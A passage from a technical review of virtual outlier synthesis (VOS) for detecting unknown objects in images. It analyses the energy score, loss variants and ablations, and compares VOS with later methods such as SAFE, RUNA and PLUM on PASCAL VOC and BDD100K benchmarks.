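| All background proposals | 63.45 | 48.1 |
| Blends of real objects, mixing parameter 0.4 | 61.23 | 44.3 |

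The energy score on a plain detector reaches 83.69 without outlier training. Only training with VOS or plain noise improves on this. GAN images make no difference, and every other source makes detection considerably worse than using no outliers.

The sources that do worst produce outliers that resemble known objects, as Du and colleagues say of the background proposals. When a proposal contains most of a car's door, training the uncertainty head to reject it also pushes the head towards rejecting cars. Selecting proposals with a high background probability removes some of these cases, which fits the increase from 66.03 to 77.26. Adding noise to a real feature can cause the same problem if the result still resembles a known object. Trained noise is optimised to push outliers away from the real features, but its AUROC is slightly lower than that of fixed noise.

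The results for outliers synthesized as images are harder to compare with those for VOS. Du and colleagues state that all variants use the same loss, but they also describe training the classifier to assign equal probability to every class on GAN images and blends. A difference between these methods and VOS could therefore come from the loss as well as the outliers. The blends also worsen ordinary detection, with mAP up to 4.6 points lower than with VOS.

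Du and colleagues also trained a detector with outlier exposure, using real outliers from OpenImages after removing objects that overlapped with the VOC classes. It reached an AUROC of 90.18 on the COCO unknowns. VOS comes within 1.5 points of this without any outlier images.

### How much of the gain needs the fitted Gaussians

On VOC, VOS scores 2.7 points of AUROC higher than plain noise, and the fitted Gaussians account for at most this difference, which is slightly more than half of the total gain. The AUROC of VOS has a standard deviation of 1.2 points over three runs, and the paper gives only a single figure for plain noise. The fitted Gaussians therefore probably help, but it is uncertain by how much.

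A second comparison comes from detectors that find objects in lidar point clouds, the three-dimensional measurements of a laser scanner. Piroli, Dallabetta and colleagues (2023), in *LS-VOS*, trained such a detector on the driving dataset KITTI with several kinds of outliers:

| Outliers used in training | AUROC (%) | FPR95 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (detector's own confidence) | 94.04 | 32.34 |
| Noise added to real features | 93.79 | 33.23 |
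| Plain Gaussian noise | 94.78 | 29.00 |
| Gaussians fitted to classes (VOS) | 95.07 | 28.35 |

The order is the same as on VOC, but here plain noise achieves 72% of the gain in AUROC and 84% of the gain in FPR95. The test also differs from the one for VOS. Piroli and colleagues count a box as an outlier if it does not overlap enough with any labelled object, for example when the detector mistakes roadside bushes for a pedestrian. That includes badly placed boxes around known objects, so the result shows how well each method catches false detections in general, not just unknown classes.

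The ranking is similar for image classifiers. *GEM-FI* (2026) uses VOS as one component of a larger method for estimating uncertainty. With CIFAR-10 as the known data and photographs of house numbers as the unknowns, replacing VOS's outliers with plain noise in feature space lowered performance, but the method kept much of its ability to detect unknowns.

Karzanov and Detyniecki tested the placement of outliers more directly by training image classifiers with the same loss on Gaussian outliers and on their own outliers. Averaged over four sets of unknowns, AUROC on CIFAR-10 was 90.77 with the Gaussian outliers and 88.28 with theirs. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the two were practically equal, at 80.76 and 80.84 respectively. Choosing the direction carefully therefore gave no consistent advantage under this loss, even though it puts outliers in very different places.

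Gaussian outliers can also make detection of unknowns worse. On photographs of industrial parts, with defective parts as the unknowns, Karzanov and Detyniecki found that VOS lowered AUROC from 94.86 to 80.37 compared with a classifier trained without outliers. On dog breeds, with similar breeds as the unknowns, it raised AUROC from 88.35 to 99.25. Both datasets have fewer than 1,400 training images, so the Gaussians may fit poorly in both cases, but the results show that the benefit depends strongly on the data.

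None of these comparisons isolates the effect of selecting unlikely draws. Piroli and colleagues generate plain noise with mean 0 and variance 1, which differs from VOS outliers in its centre, scale and correlations between coordinates, as well as in the absence of selection. A direct test would train one detector on the least likely of 10,000 draws and another on ordinary draws from the same Gaussians, but Du and colleagues do not report one. The two kinds of draw differ by only 8% in distance, so under the Gaussian model there is little reason to expect a large difference between the detectors.

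## The energy score and the uncertainty head

VOS reduces the logits of each real object and each virtual outlier to a single number, the energy score. The uncertainty head, a small network, turns this number into a probability that the object is in-distribution.

### From logits to energy

In *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020) proposed the energy score for image classifiers:

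$$E(\mathbf{x})=-\log\sum_{k=1}^{K}e^{f_k(\mathbf{x})}$$

An input with higher energy is more likely to be unknown. In VOS, the energy sums over the $K$ known classes and leaves out background. The largest logit usually dominates the sum, so the energy is roughly minus the largest logit.

Suppose a detector has three classes. A real object with logits (6, 1, 0) has energy $-\log(403.4+2.7+1)=-6.01$. A virtual outlier with logits (0.5, 0.2, 0.1) has energy $-\log(1.65+1.22+1.11)=-1.38$, which is higher, as it should be for an outlier.

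The softmax also separates these two, with largest probabilities of 0.99 and 0.41, but Liu and colleagues show that it discards some of the information in the logits. The logarithm of the largest softmax probability equals $E+f_{\max}$, where $f_{\max}$ is the largest logit. Known inputs tend to have lower energy and a higher $f_{\max}$, so the two terms partly cancel. In one of their examples, a classifier trained on CIFAR-10 gives a CIFAR-10 image a confidence of 1.0 and a photograph of a house number 0.99. Their energies, −11.19 and −7.11, are much easier to tell apart.

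Replacing the softmax score with energy lowered that classifier's average FPR95 over six sets of unknown images from 51.04 to 33.01, but raised AUROC by only about one point. Du and colleagues found a similar pattern in plain detectors. With COCO images as the unknowns, energy lowered FPR95 by 14.1 points on VOC and 20.9 on BDD100K, while AUROC rose by 0.2 and 1.6 points.

### A learned weight for each class

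For detectors, Du and colleagues add a weight $w_k$ for each class and learn it during training:

$$E(\mathbf{x},\mathbf{b})=-\log\sum_{k=1}^{K}w_k\,e^{f_k(\mathbf{x},\mathbf{b})}$$

Since $w_k e^{f_k}=e^{f_k+\log w_k}$, the weight $w_k$ effectively adds $\log w_k$ to the logit of class $k$. This offset applies only in the energy and doesn't affect the class probabilities. The pytorch-ood code passes the weights through a ReLU, so none can be negative, and a class whose weight reaches zero contributes nothing to the energy.

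The weights compensate for class imbalance. Under the Gaussian model, the logit of class $k$ includes $\log\pi_k$, the logarithm of the class frequency. If cars were 100 times as common as trains, this term would put the logit for "train" 4.6 lower than the logit for "car". A typical train could then have an energy 4.6 higher than a typical car and look more like an unknown object. A larger weight for "train" would correct this.

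Training may not move the weights in that direction. VOS draws the same number of outliers from every class, but common classes have more real objects. Raising the weight of a common class therefore lowers the energy of many real objects but few outliers, so the loss may favour common classes. Du and colleagues plotted the learned weights for BDD100K and found a consistent trend with the number of training objects per class. The plot shows that the weights reflect class frequency, but not whether they make rare classes easier to recognise as known.

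### The logistic loss

The stated goal of the uncertainty loss is negative energy for real objects and positive energy for virtual outliers. Du and colleagues first write it as a 0/1 loss:

$$\mathbb{E}_{v}\,\mathbf{1}\{E(v)>0\}+\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbf{1}\{E(x)\le 0\}$$

Here $v$ is a virtual outlier, $x$ is a real object, and the indicator $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 when the condition in braces holds. The inequalities appear to be reversed. Minimising this expression would penalise outliers for having positive energy and real objects for having negative energy, the opposite of the goal. The slip has no effect on the method, because the smooth loss that replaces it in training points the right way:

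$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{unc}}=\mathbb{E}_{v}\left[-\log\frac{1}{1+e^{-\phi(E(v))}}\right]+\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[-\log\frac{e^{-\phi(E(x))}}{1+e^{-\phi(E(x))}}\right]$$

The function $\phi$ is the uncertainty head, a two-layer network with 512 hidden units and a ReLU between the layers. It takes the energy as its only input. The probability that an object is in-distribution is

$$p=\frac{e^{-\phi(E)}}{1+e^{-\phi(E)}}$$

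A real object therefore contributes $-\log p$ to the loss and an outlier contributes $-\log(1-p)$. This is the ordinary logistic loss for a binary classifier.

The head is useful because zero is an arbitrary place to divide energies. If all 20 logits of a VOC detector are zero, no class stands out, yet the energy is $-\log 20$, or −3.0. The head can learn to put the boundary somewhere else. If it computes $\phi(E)=E+3$, for example, the boundary lies at an energy of −3, and the three-class example with unit weights works out as follows:

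| | Real object | Virtual outlier |
|---|---|---|
| Logits | (6, 1, 0) | (0.5, 0.2, 0.1) |
| Energy $E$ | −6.01 | −1.38 |
| Head output $\phi(E)$ | −3.01 | 1.62 |
| Probability of being ID | 0.95 | 0.17 |
| Loss | 0.048 | 0.181 |

The two losses add up to 0.229. The total training loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}}+\mathcal{L}_{\text{loc}}+\beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{unc}},\qquad\beta=0.1$$

where the first two terms are the detector's usual losses for labels and box positions. This pair thus adds about 0.023 to the total.

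In pytorch-ood, the queues store features without their gradients, so training on a virtual outlier can change only the classification layer, the class weights and the uncertainty head. Training on real objects also changes the earlier layers, which compute the region features.

At test time, the detector computes the energy of each predicted box and passes it through the uncertainty head to get $p$. It flags the box as unknown if $p$ is below the threshold $\gamma$.

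This score is a probability, which Du and colleagues count as an advantage, but it refers to the training mixture of real objects and virtual outliers. A value of 0.95 therefore does not mean that 95% of such boxes on a real road contain known objects. FPR95 and AUROC depend only on how the score ranks the boxes. If $\phi$ always rises with energy, ranking by $p$ gives the same order as ranking by energy, and the head can affect these metrics only through its influence on training. A ReLU network need not always rise with its input, so the nonlinear head could in principle reorder some boxes.

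### Does energy track log density?

Liu and colleagues justify the energy score by linking it to probability density. If $e^{f_k(\mathbf{x})}$ is proportional to the joint density of input $\mathbf{x}$ and class $k$, then summing over classes gives

$$\log p(\mathbf{x})=-E(\mathbf{x})-\log Z$$

where $Z$ is a normalising constant. Nobody can easily compute $Z$, but *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) notes that it is the same for every input, so leaving it out does not change the ranking. Du and colleagues make a similar argument for VOS. They start from the softmax, which gives $p(y\mid\mathbf{x})$ as a ratio, and match its denominator to $p(\mathbf{x})$ up to an unknown factor.

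The difficulty is that this factor can differ between inputs. Adding any function $c(\mathbf{x})$ to every logit, including the one for background, doesn't change the softmax probabilities, because $e^{c(\mathbf{x})}$ cancels, so it doesn't change the cross-entropy loss either. The energy, however, changes to $E(\mathbf{x})-c(\mathbf{x})$. *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model* (2019) describes this as an extra degree of freedom in the logits and uses it to define a density over inputs. Learning that density requires a generative training objective, which Liu and colleagues consider hard to compute and unstable in practice.

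In the example, adding 10 to each of the outlier's logits gives (10.5, 10.2, 10.1). The largest probability is still 0.41, but the energy is now −11.38, far below the real object's −6.01. Two detectors could therefore produce identical class probabilities but classify a different one of these inputs as unknown. A detector can easily produce such shifts, because adding the same vector to every class's weights adds the same amount to all logits.

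The gap remains even if features follow the Gaussian model that VOS assumes. When the logits are the ideal ones for that model,

$$\log p(h)=-E(h)-\tfrac12\,h^\top\Sigma^{-1}h+\text{const}$$

The quadratic term cancels in the softmax, so the logits do not need to contain it. For example, take away that term and the constants for one feature and two equally common classes, with means −2 and 2 and variance 1, and the logits are $-2h-2$ and $2h-2$. The energy is then −2 at $h=2$, the centre of a class, and −10 at $h=6$. The point at $h=6$ therefore counts as much more familiar under the energy score, although its density is about 3,000 times lower.

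The way cross-entropy changes the logits helps explain why energy nevertheless works fairly well on plain detectors. Liu and colleagues show that each step raises the logit of the correct class and lowers the others. If the correct class already has the highest probability, this lowers the energy overall, though the effect shrinks as confidence approaches 1. On background regions, the same loss lowers the logits of all known classes and so raises the energy. But the changes across all classes, including background, always sum to zero, so cross-entropy never acts on the common level of the logits, which is what $c(\mathbf{x})$ changes.

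The uncertainty loss does act on it. In the example, the loss lowers all three of the outlier's logits, in the proportions 0.41, 0.31 and 0.28, and raises the real object's logits, almost entirely the first one. If all three of the outlier's logits were 10 higher, cross-entropy would not change, but the outlier's loss would rise from 0.18 to 8.38. With this loss, training strongly favours the detector that gives the outlier the higher energy, even though the two detectors agree on every class probability.

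With a flexible enough network and enough data, a logistic loss of this form drives $-\phi(E)$ towards the logarithm of the ratio of the density of real features to the density of virtual outliers, so energy still does not measure density itself. The loss does little to constrain the score in parts of feature space that contain neither real features nor virtual outliers. The score of an unfamiliar object, such as a moose, therefore still depends on how the network generalises.

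*FEVER-OOD* (2024), a study of vulnerabilities in free-energy detection, includes VOS among the methods that rely on this score. If two region features differ only in directions that the linear classification layer maps to zero, they have identical logits and therefore identical energies, so no head that receives only the energy can separate them.

### Other forms of the loss

Du and colleagues compared their loss with three alternatives. One keeps the logistic loss but fixes every class weight at 1. Another drops the energy-based loss and teaches the classification layer to put virtual outliers in an extra class, $K+1$. The last is the squared hinge loss that Liu and colleagues used with real outlier images:

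$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\max(0,\,E(x)-m_{\text{in}})^2\big]+\mathbb{E}_{v}\big[\max(0,\,m_{\text{out}}-E(v))^2\big]$$

It penalises real objects with energy above a margin $m_{\text{in}}$ and outliers with energy below a margin $m_{\text{out}}$. With margins of −5 and −2, both inputs in the example would already have zero loss, whereas the logistic loss would keep pushing their energies apart. The method requires choosing two margins, but it is still in use, and *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026) includes it in a comparison of methods for classifying plant diseases.

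The VOS uncertainty head was originally a logistic regression, in which $\phi$ is a linear function of energy. According to a note dated 8 May 2022 in a copy of the official repository's instructions on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, new results with a nonlinear network in its place were "slightly better". The table therefore gives results for both heads, with COCO unknowns throughout.

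| Variant | BDD100K FPR95 (%) | BDD100K AUROC (%) | BDD100K mAP (%) | VOC FPR95 (%) | VOC AUROC (%) | VOC mAP (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOS, nonlinear head | 44.27 | 86.87 | 31.3 | 47.53 | 88.70 | 48.9 |
| VOS, linear head | 46.08 | 86.93 | 31.3 | 49.02 | 88.66 | 48.6 |
| Constant class weights | 49.25 | 85.35 | 30.9 | 51.59 | 88.64 | 48.9 |
| Extra class | 52.98 | 85.91 | 30.1 | 65.25 | 85.26 | 47.0 |
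| Squared hinge loss | 54.29 | 83.47 | 29.5 | 49.75 | 87.90 | 46.5 |

The nonlinear head is slightly better than the linear one. It lowers FPR95 by 1.8 points on BDD100K and 1.5 on VOC, both less than one standard deviation over three runs, and AUROC hardly changes. In the pytorch-ood code, the suggested head is a linear layer, as in the older design.

The figures for the three alternatives did not change with the revision, so they probably come from the earlier experiments. That makes the linear head the fairer one to compare them with. On BDD100K, its advantage over the hinge loss is 8.2 points of FPR95 instead of 10.0, and its advantage over constant weights is 3.2 points instead of 5.0.

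The evidence for learned class weights is modest. They improve FPR95 by about 3 points on both datasets, but this is comparable to the variation between runs, and each alternative has only one reported figure. They make no difference to AUROC on VOC but improve it by 1.6 points on BDD100K, which would fit the idea that the weights matter more where classes are less balanced. On BDD100K, VOS with constant weights still achieves about three quarters of the linear-head version's gain in FPR95 over the energy score on a plain detector, so most of the benefit comes from training on virtual outliers.

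On BDD100K, the hinge loss is the worst of the alternatives on both metrics for unknowns, but on VOC its FPR95 is within a point of the linear head's. It lowers mAP by about 2 points on both datasets. Better margins might change these results, and a single trial cannot show whether the loss itself is poor or the margins were poorly chosen.

On VOC, the extra class gives an FPR95 of 65.25, worse than the 56.89 of a plain detector with the energy score. Du and colleagues attribute this to the harder classification task. Under the Gaussian model, virtual outliers have nearly the same logits as real objects, so an extra class would take probability from the correct label on many known objects. The drop in mAP on both datasets fits this explanation.

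### The weight of the loss

Du and colleagues describe the logistic loss as free of hyperparameters. It has no margins, but its weight $\beta$ in the total loss matters a great deal. They tested five values on VOC, again with speckle-noised validation images as the unknowns:

| Loss weight $\beta$ | FPR95 (%) | AUROC (%) | mAP (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 59.20 | 82.64 | 48.8 |
| 0.05 | 57.21 | 83.27 | 48.9 |
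| 0.1 | 54.69 | 83.41 | 48.7 |
| 0.15 | 59.32 | 77.47 | 48.5 |
| 0.5 | 99.33 | 57.46 | 36.4 |

Setting the weight too high does more harm than setting it too low. Cutting it to a tenth of the chosen value lowers AUROC by less than a point, but raising it by half lowers AUROC by six points. At a weight of 0.5, the detector accepts almost every unknown object at the 95% threshold, which is worse than random scoring, and mAP on ordinary detection falls by 12 points.

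mAP can fall because the uncertainty loss and the classification loss share the same logits. If the outliers resemble real objects in the directions that determine the logits, lowering the outliers' logits also lowers those of real objects. The classification loss can correct for this when the uncertainty loss has a small weight, but apparently not when the weight is large. The chosen weight of 0.1 is close to the point where performance begins to fall, and since the test covers only VOC, another dataset may need a smaller weight.

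### When to start

VOS adds the uncertainty loss only after two thirds of the training, once the features separate the classes well enough for the Gaussian fit. Outliers from an earlier fit would also train the head on a layout of feature space that later steps will change. The full results on VOC, where training lasts 18,000 iterations, with the same noisy images, are:

| Starting iteration | FPR95 (%) | AUROC (%) |
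|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 60.01 | 78.55 |
| 4,000 | 61.47 | 79.85 |
| 6,000 | 59.62 | 79.97 |
| 8,000 | 56.85 | 80.64 |
| 10,000 | 49.55 | 83.22 |
| 12,000 | 54.69 | 83.41 |
| 14,000 | 55.39 | 81.37 |
| 16,000 | 59.36 | 82.70 |

Every start from iteration 10,000 onwards gives a higher AUROC than every earlier start, which supports starting late. The best starting point is less certain, because starting at 10,000 gives an FPR95 five points lower than the chosen 12,000 and nearly the same AUROC. Starting at 16,000 instead of 12,000 cuts training with outliers from 6,000 steps to 2,000 but lowers AUROC by only 0.7 points. The uncertainty loss therefore seems to depend more on a settled feature space than on long training.

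## Results on PASCAL VOC and BDD100K

Du and colleagues compared VOS with eight earlier methods on both training sets, using unknown objects from COCO and OpenImages for each. They trained the BDD100K detectors for 90,000 iterations, five times as long as the VOC detectors. They ran VOS three times in each setting and reported the mean and standard deviation, but gave only one figure for each earlier method.

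All the methods use Faster R-CNN with ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer convolutional backbone. Du and colleagues also trained VOS with a newer backbone, RegNetX-4.0GF. Five of the earlier methods compute a score from a plain detector after training, and the other three retrain the detector. One of these three uses GAN-generated images as outliers. Generalized ODIN redesigns the classification layer. CSI also trains the detector to recognise the angle of a rotated object and to tell individual objects apart.

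The scores depend on fairly few boxes. *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (Lee, Park and Kang, 2026) reports how many boxes plain ResNet-50 detectors placed above the confidence threshold on the same images. The VOC detector produced 17,155 boxes on known-object images, 1,216 on COCO and 2,171 on OpenImages. The BDD100K detector produced 206,339 on known-object images, 2,382 on COCO and 1,312 on OpenImages. One percentage point of FPR95 for the BDD100K detector is therefore only about 13 boxes when the unknown objects come from OpenImages.

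### VOS against earlier methods

The table leaves out three of the weaker post-hoc scores, including the Mahalanobis distance. All values are percentages. The VOS figures are means over three runs, with standard deviations between 0.9 and 2.9 points for FPR95 and between 0.2 and 2.1 points for AUROC.

| Training set | Method | FPR95, COCO | FPR95, OpenImages | AUROC, COCO | AUROC, OpenImages | mAP |
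|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC | Largest softmax probability | 70.99 | 73.13 | 83.45 | 81.91 | 48.7 |
| VOC | Energy score | 56.89 | 58.69 | 83.69 | 82.98 | 48.7 |
| VOC | Generalized ODIN | 59.57 | 70.28 | 83.12 | 79.23 | 48.1 |
| VOC | CSI | 59.91 | 57.41 | 81.83 | 82.95 | 48.1 |
| VOC | GAN images | 60.93 | 59.97 | 83.67 | 82.67 | 48.5 |
| VOC | VOS, ResNet-50 | 47.53 | 51.33 | 88.70 | 85.23 | 48.9 |
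| VOC | VOS, RegNetX | 47.77 | 48.33 | 89.00 | 87.59 | 51.6 |
| BDD100K | Largest softmax probability | 80.94 | 79.04 | 75.87 | 77.38 | 31.2 |
| BDD100K | Energy score | 60.06 | 54.97 | 77.48 | 79.60 | 31.2 |
| BDD100K | Generalized ODIN | 57.27 | 50.17 | 85.22 | 87.18 | 31.8 |
| BDD100K | CSI | 47.10 | 37.06 | 84.09 | 87.99 | 30.6 |
| BDD100K | GAN images | 57.03 | 50.61 | 78.82 | 81.25 | 31.4 |
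| BDD100K | VOS, ResNet-50 | 44.27 | 35.54 | 86.87 | 88.52 | 31.3 |
| BDD100K | VOS, RegNetX | 36.61 | 27.24 | 89.08 | 92.13 | 32.5 |

VOS lowers FPR95 by up to 9.36 points, according to the paper's abstract. That figure comes from VOC with COCO unknowns, where VOS reaches 47.53 and the best earlier method, the energy score, reaches 56.89. The difference is about three times the standard deviation of VOS. With OpenImages unknowns, VOS leads CSI by 6.08 points.

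VOS's lead is much smaller on BDD100K. With the same backbone, it is 2.83 points better than CSI on COCO and 1.52 points better on OpenImages, with standard deviations of 2.0 and 1.7 for VOS. If CSI varies as much between runs, these differences could easily be due to chance. The lead in AUROC is within one standard deviation on both COCO and OpenImages.

Lee, Park and Kang retested the published VOS weights. On BDD100K, they measured an FPR95 of 45.88 with COCO unknowns and 37.00 with OpenImages, compared with CSI's published 37.06 on the latter. VOS kept more of its advantage on VOC, where the published weights had an FPR95 of 46.35 with COCO unknowns, against 57.40 for the energy score in the same tests.

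The case for VOS on BDD100K is stronger for users who are less willing to lose accuracy in ordinary detection. CSI lowers mAP from 31.2 to 30.6, while VOS has an mAP of 31.3. Among the earlier methods with an mAP of at least 31.2, the lowest FPR95 is 57.03 on COCO and 50.17 on OpenImages. The FPR95 of VOS is 12.8 and 14.6 points lower, respectively.

The best FPR95 figures on BDD100K, 36.61 and 27.24, come from VOS with a RegNetX backbone, which Du and colleagues did not test with any of the earlier methods. Switching to RegNetX lowers the FPR95 of VOS by 7.7 and 8.3 points, several times its lead over CSI. RegNetX also detects known objects better, so comparing these figures with those of the earlier methods does not isolate the effect of virtual outliers.

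FPR95 also doesn't account for changes in the number of boxes. On BDD100K with ResNet-50, Du and colleagues found that VOS draws 25% more boxes on unknown objects than a plain detector does. If the increase is the same on the COCO images, then for every 100 boxes from the plain detector, of which the energy score accepts 60 as known, VOS would draw 125 and accept 55. FPR95 falls by about a quarter, but the number of unknown objects accepted as known would fall by only 8%. The extra boxes are useful for finding unknown objects, since VOS flags many of them, but they help less with reducing false detections of cars and pedestrians.

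### Compared with real outlier images

On VOC with COCO unknowns, outlier exposure raised AUROC from 83.69 with the energy score to 90.18. VOS reached 88.70, achieving about three quarters of that improvement without collecting any outlier images.

The 1.48-point gap is only slightly larger than the standard deviation of VOS, and outlier exposure has only one reported figure. The two methods also use different losses, with outlier exposure acting on the class probabilities and VOS on the energy, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of outlier quality. Du and colleagues did not repeat the comparison on BDD100K, where household photographs might poorly represent the unknown objects a car encounters.

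### A nearest-neighbour baseline

The 2022 comparison left out a simple post-hoc score that does well on BDD100K. The score is the distance from a new region feature to its $k$-th nearest neighbour among the stored region features of training objects. It needs no Gaussian assumption or retraining. In *SAFE*, Wilson, Fischer and colleagues (2022) applied it to the plain ResNet-50 detector with $k=100$, the setting that gave their strongest results.

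On BDD100K, the nearest-neighbour method reached an FPR95 of 47.28 with COCO unknowns and 44.50 with OpenImages. VOS had a lower FPR95, by 3.0 and 9.0 points respectively, but the two methods were practically equal in AUROC, at 87.45 and 88.37 for nearest neighbours and 86.87 and 88.52 for VOS.

Lee, Park and Kang's own implementation did better, with FPR95 values of 42.53 and 39.41 and AUROC values of 90.11 and 90.83. In their tests, it beat the published VOS weights on every measure except FPR95 with OpenImages unknowns. A plain detector with a better scoring function than energy can therefore separate known from unknown objects on BDD100K about as well as VOS does.

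VOS has a clearer advantage on VOC with COCO unknowns, where Wilson and colleagues measured an FPR95 of 54.50 and an AUROC of 86.07 for nearest neighbours, both worse than for VOS. Nearest neighbours still did far better than the Mahalanobis distance, which was near chance on the same kind of features. This suggests that much of the Mahalanobis distance's failure comes from the Gaussian fit rather than from a lack of information in the features.

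### SAFE: a separate network on a frozen detector

Wilson and colleagues' own method, SAFE, adds a small network to a trained detector without changing the detector. This network takes its input from the backbone instead of the region feature. Wilson and colleagues chose the backbone layers based on two findings about image classifiers. First, residual connections, which add a layer's input to a later output, help keep different inputs apart in feature space. Second, batch normalisation rescales activations using averages from the training data, and unfamiliar inputs can produce unusually large activations because those averages do not suit them. ResNet-50 has four layers where a convolution on a residual connection leads directly into batch normalisation, and SAFE uses these four.

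For each predicted box, SAFE pools the four feature maps inside the box and joins the results into one vector. A three-layer network turns this vector into a score between 0 and 1. To train it, Wilson and colleagues make a perturbed copy of each training image:

$$x' = x+\epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x J)$$

Here $J$ is a training loss, and the formula creates an adversarial perturbation by moving every pixel by $\epsilon$ in the direction that increases the loss. The method takes the boxes predicted on the clean image, extracts the vectors for those boxes from both versions of the image, and trains the small network to distinguish the clean vectors from the perturbed ones. Like VOS, SAFE learns from artificial outliers, but each one comes from an altered image of a known object.

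On BDD100K with ResNet-50, SAFE reaches an FPR95 of 32.56 with COCO unknowns and 16.04 with OpenImages, compared with 44.27 and 35.54 for VOS. These are averages over five random seeds, with standard deviations below one point. The difference is larger on VOC with OpenImages unknowns, where SAFE reaches 20.06 and VOS 51.33.

VOC with COCO unknowns is the exception. SAFE's FPR95 of 47.40 is nearly the same as that of VOS, but its AUROC is only 80.30, compared with 88.70 for VOS and 83.69 for the energy score. Two methods can have similar FPR95 but different AUROC because FPR95 doesn't measure how high the accepted unknowns score. These values imply that the unknown boxes SAFE accepts outscore roughly 40% of known boxes on average, compared with about 20% for VOS.

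The choice of layers affects the results. Wilson and colleagues trained the same small network on random sets of 16 other layers and got an average FPR95 of 66.10 on VOC with OpenImages unknowns. Using all 60 convolutional layers gave 26.73, still worse than using the four chosen layers. With COCO unknowns, all 60 layers gave an AUROC of 81.30, slightly higher than the four layers did.

A later check makes SAFE's scores look less impressive. In this benchmark, known and unknown objects come from different image collections, so a method can do well by recognising the collection. Lee, Park and Kang replaced the known objects from VOC with objects of the same classes from COCO, where the unknown objects also came from. SAFE's AUROC fell by 28.4 points, to about chance, while VOS's changed by 0.1.

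They also placed boxes on background, where there is no object and the AUROC should therefore be 50%. On BDD100K, SAFE's AUROC was more than 43 points from 50% and VOS's was about 13 points from it. SAFE may be sensitive to such differences because it is trained to detect small changes in pixels, which has little to do with what an object is. Its results on BDD100K are therefore weak evidence that it would flag a moose on the roads shown in its training images.

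### Results from 2025 and 2026

Recent methods have lowered FPR95 further by using a second, much larger model. *RUNA* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses CLIP, which maps images and short texts to comparable vectors. For each box from a frozen detector, one CLIP encoder processes the cropped object and another processes the whole image. RUNA averages the two outputs and compares the result with the text "a photo of a" followed by each known class name. If no class matches well, RUNA treats the object as unknown. Zhang and colleagues fine-tune only a final projection layer, using ten labelled objects per class.

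With the same ResNet-50 detector design, RUNA reaches an FPR95 of 16.85 on BDD100K with COCO unknowns and 9.95 with OpenImages unknowns. On VOC, the figures are 30.67 and 26.07. Much of this performance comes from fine-tuning, since the BDD100K figures are 36.96 and 29.42 without it.

RUNA uses information that VOS lacks. CLIP's captioned training images very probably included zebras, pizzas and most other unknowns in the test, so these objects are unknown only to the detector. The scene also helps, since before fine-tuning, the whole-image encoder alone has an FPR95 of 39.24 on BDD100K with COCO unknowns, compared with 62.17 for the encoder that receives only the cropped object. Known objects in this test come from road scenes and most of the unknowns do not, so part of that advantage might disappear for an unknown animal on a road.

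*UNI-OOD* (2026) also builds on vision-language models and names RUNA as the previous best method for single objects. According to *SAM3-O2D2* (Görnhardt, Bartels and Fingscheidt, 2026), UNI-OOD improves on RUNA by encoding the object and its background separately.

Görnhardt and colleagues' own method uses SAM 3, a model that finds every instance of the object named in a text prompt. If the detector labels a box "cow", the method prompts SAM 3 to find cows in the image. The detector's box counts as known if SAM 3 returns a sufficiently confident box whose intersection over union with it is at least 0.2. An elephant labelled "cow" fails this test because SAM 3 finds no cow there.

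Its FPR95 is lower than the figures given above for VOS, SAFE and RUNA on all four pairings:

| Training set | FPR95, COCO | FPR95, OpenImages | AUROC, COCO | AUROC, OpenImages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC | 6.56 | 16.52 | 97.52 | 94.62 |
| BDD100K | 4.55 | 5.00 | 98.46 | 98.40 |

These numbers are not directly comparable with the others because Görnhardt and colleagues use Deformable DETR, a transformer-based detector, and test on only the first 400 images of VOC and of each set of unknowns, and the first 200 of BDD100K. In their comparison, the next best method overall is RONIN, which repaints each object as its predicted class and checks how much the object changes. Its FPR95 with COCO unknowns is 25.36 on VOC and 26.03 on BDD100K.

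The SAM 3 check adds about 0.1 seconds per image to the detector's own time on a data-centre graphics processor. It is also weaker on small objects, with AUROC on VOC with COCO unknowns falling from 98.29 for large objects to 90.76 for small ones. This matters for driving, where many objects are distant. Faults in the test images also matter more at such low error rates, and *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Real-time Object Detection* (2026) reports fundamental flaws in widely used benchmarks.

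### A Gaussian score that works

Lee, Park and Kang show that strong results do not require a second model. Their method, PLUM, uses a Mahalanobis distance with class means and a tied covariance, like the score that fails on VOC, but it pools features from the last stage of the backbone, before the layers built only for the known classes, and rescales each vector to length 1. It also pulls the estimated covariance towards a multiple of the identity matrix, which reduces the estimation error.

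PLUM then compares each box only with known boxes that are similar in size and touch the image border in the same way. Small and cropped objects tend to lie farther from the class means even when they are known, so a single threshold rejects too many of them and accepts large unknown objects. The method requires no training and uses no outliers.

The table gives AUROC and then FPR95 for methods on a ResNet-50 Faster R-CNN. The figures come from each method's own paper, except those for the energy score, which are from Du and colleagues, and those for nearest neighbours, which are from Wilson and colleagues.

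| Method | VOC, COCO | VOC, OpenImages | BDD100K, COCO | BDD100K, OpenImages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy score | 83.69 / 56.89 | 82.98 / 58.69 | 77.48 / 60.06 | 79.60 / 54.97 |
| Nearest neighbours | 86.07 / 54.50 | 85.08 / 55.73 | 87.45 / 47.28 | 88.37 / 44.50 |
| VOS | 88.70 / 47.53 | 85.23 / 51.33 | 86.87 / 44.27 | 88.52 / 35.54 |
| SAFE | 80.30 / 47.40 | 92.28 / 20.06 | 88.96 / 32.56 | 94.64 / 16.04 |
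| RUNA | 92.48 / 30.67 | 93.63 / 26.07 | 93.92 / 16.85 | 96.76 / 9.95 |
| PLUM | 91.46 / 44.16 | 94.50 / 29.25 | 95.07 / 24.35 | 97.51 / 13.87 |

RUNA has a lower FPR95 than PLUM in all four columns, but PLUM has a higher AUROC in three of them without using CLIP. Both beat VOS in every column, and neither retrains the detector. On VOC with OpenImages unknowns, PLUM's AUROC on background boxes is 73.5%, so part of its success there comes from recognising the image collection. In the other three columns, its background AUROC is within 6 points of the ideal 50%.

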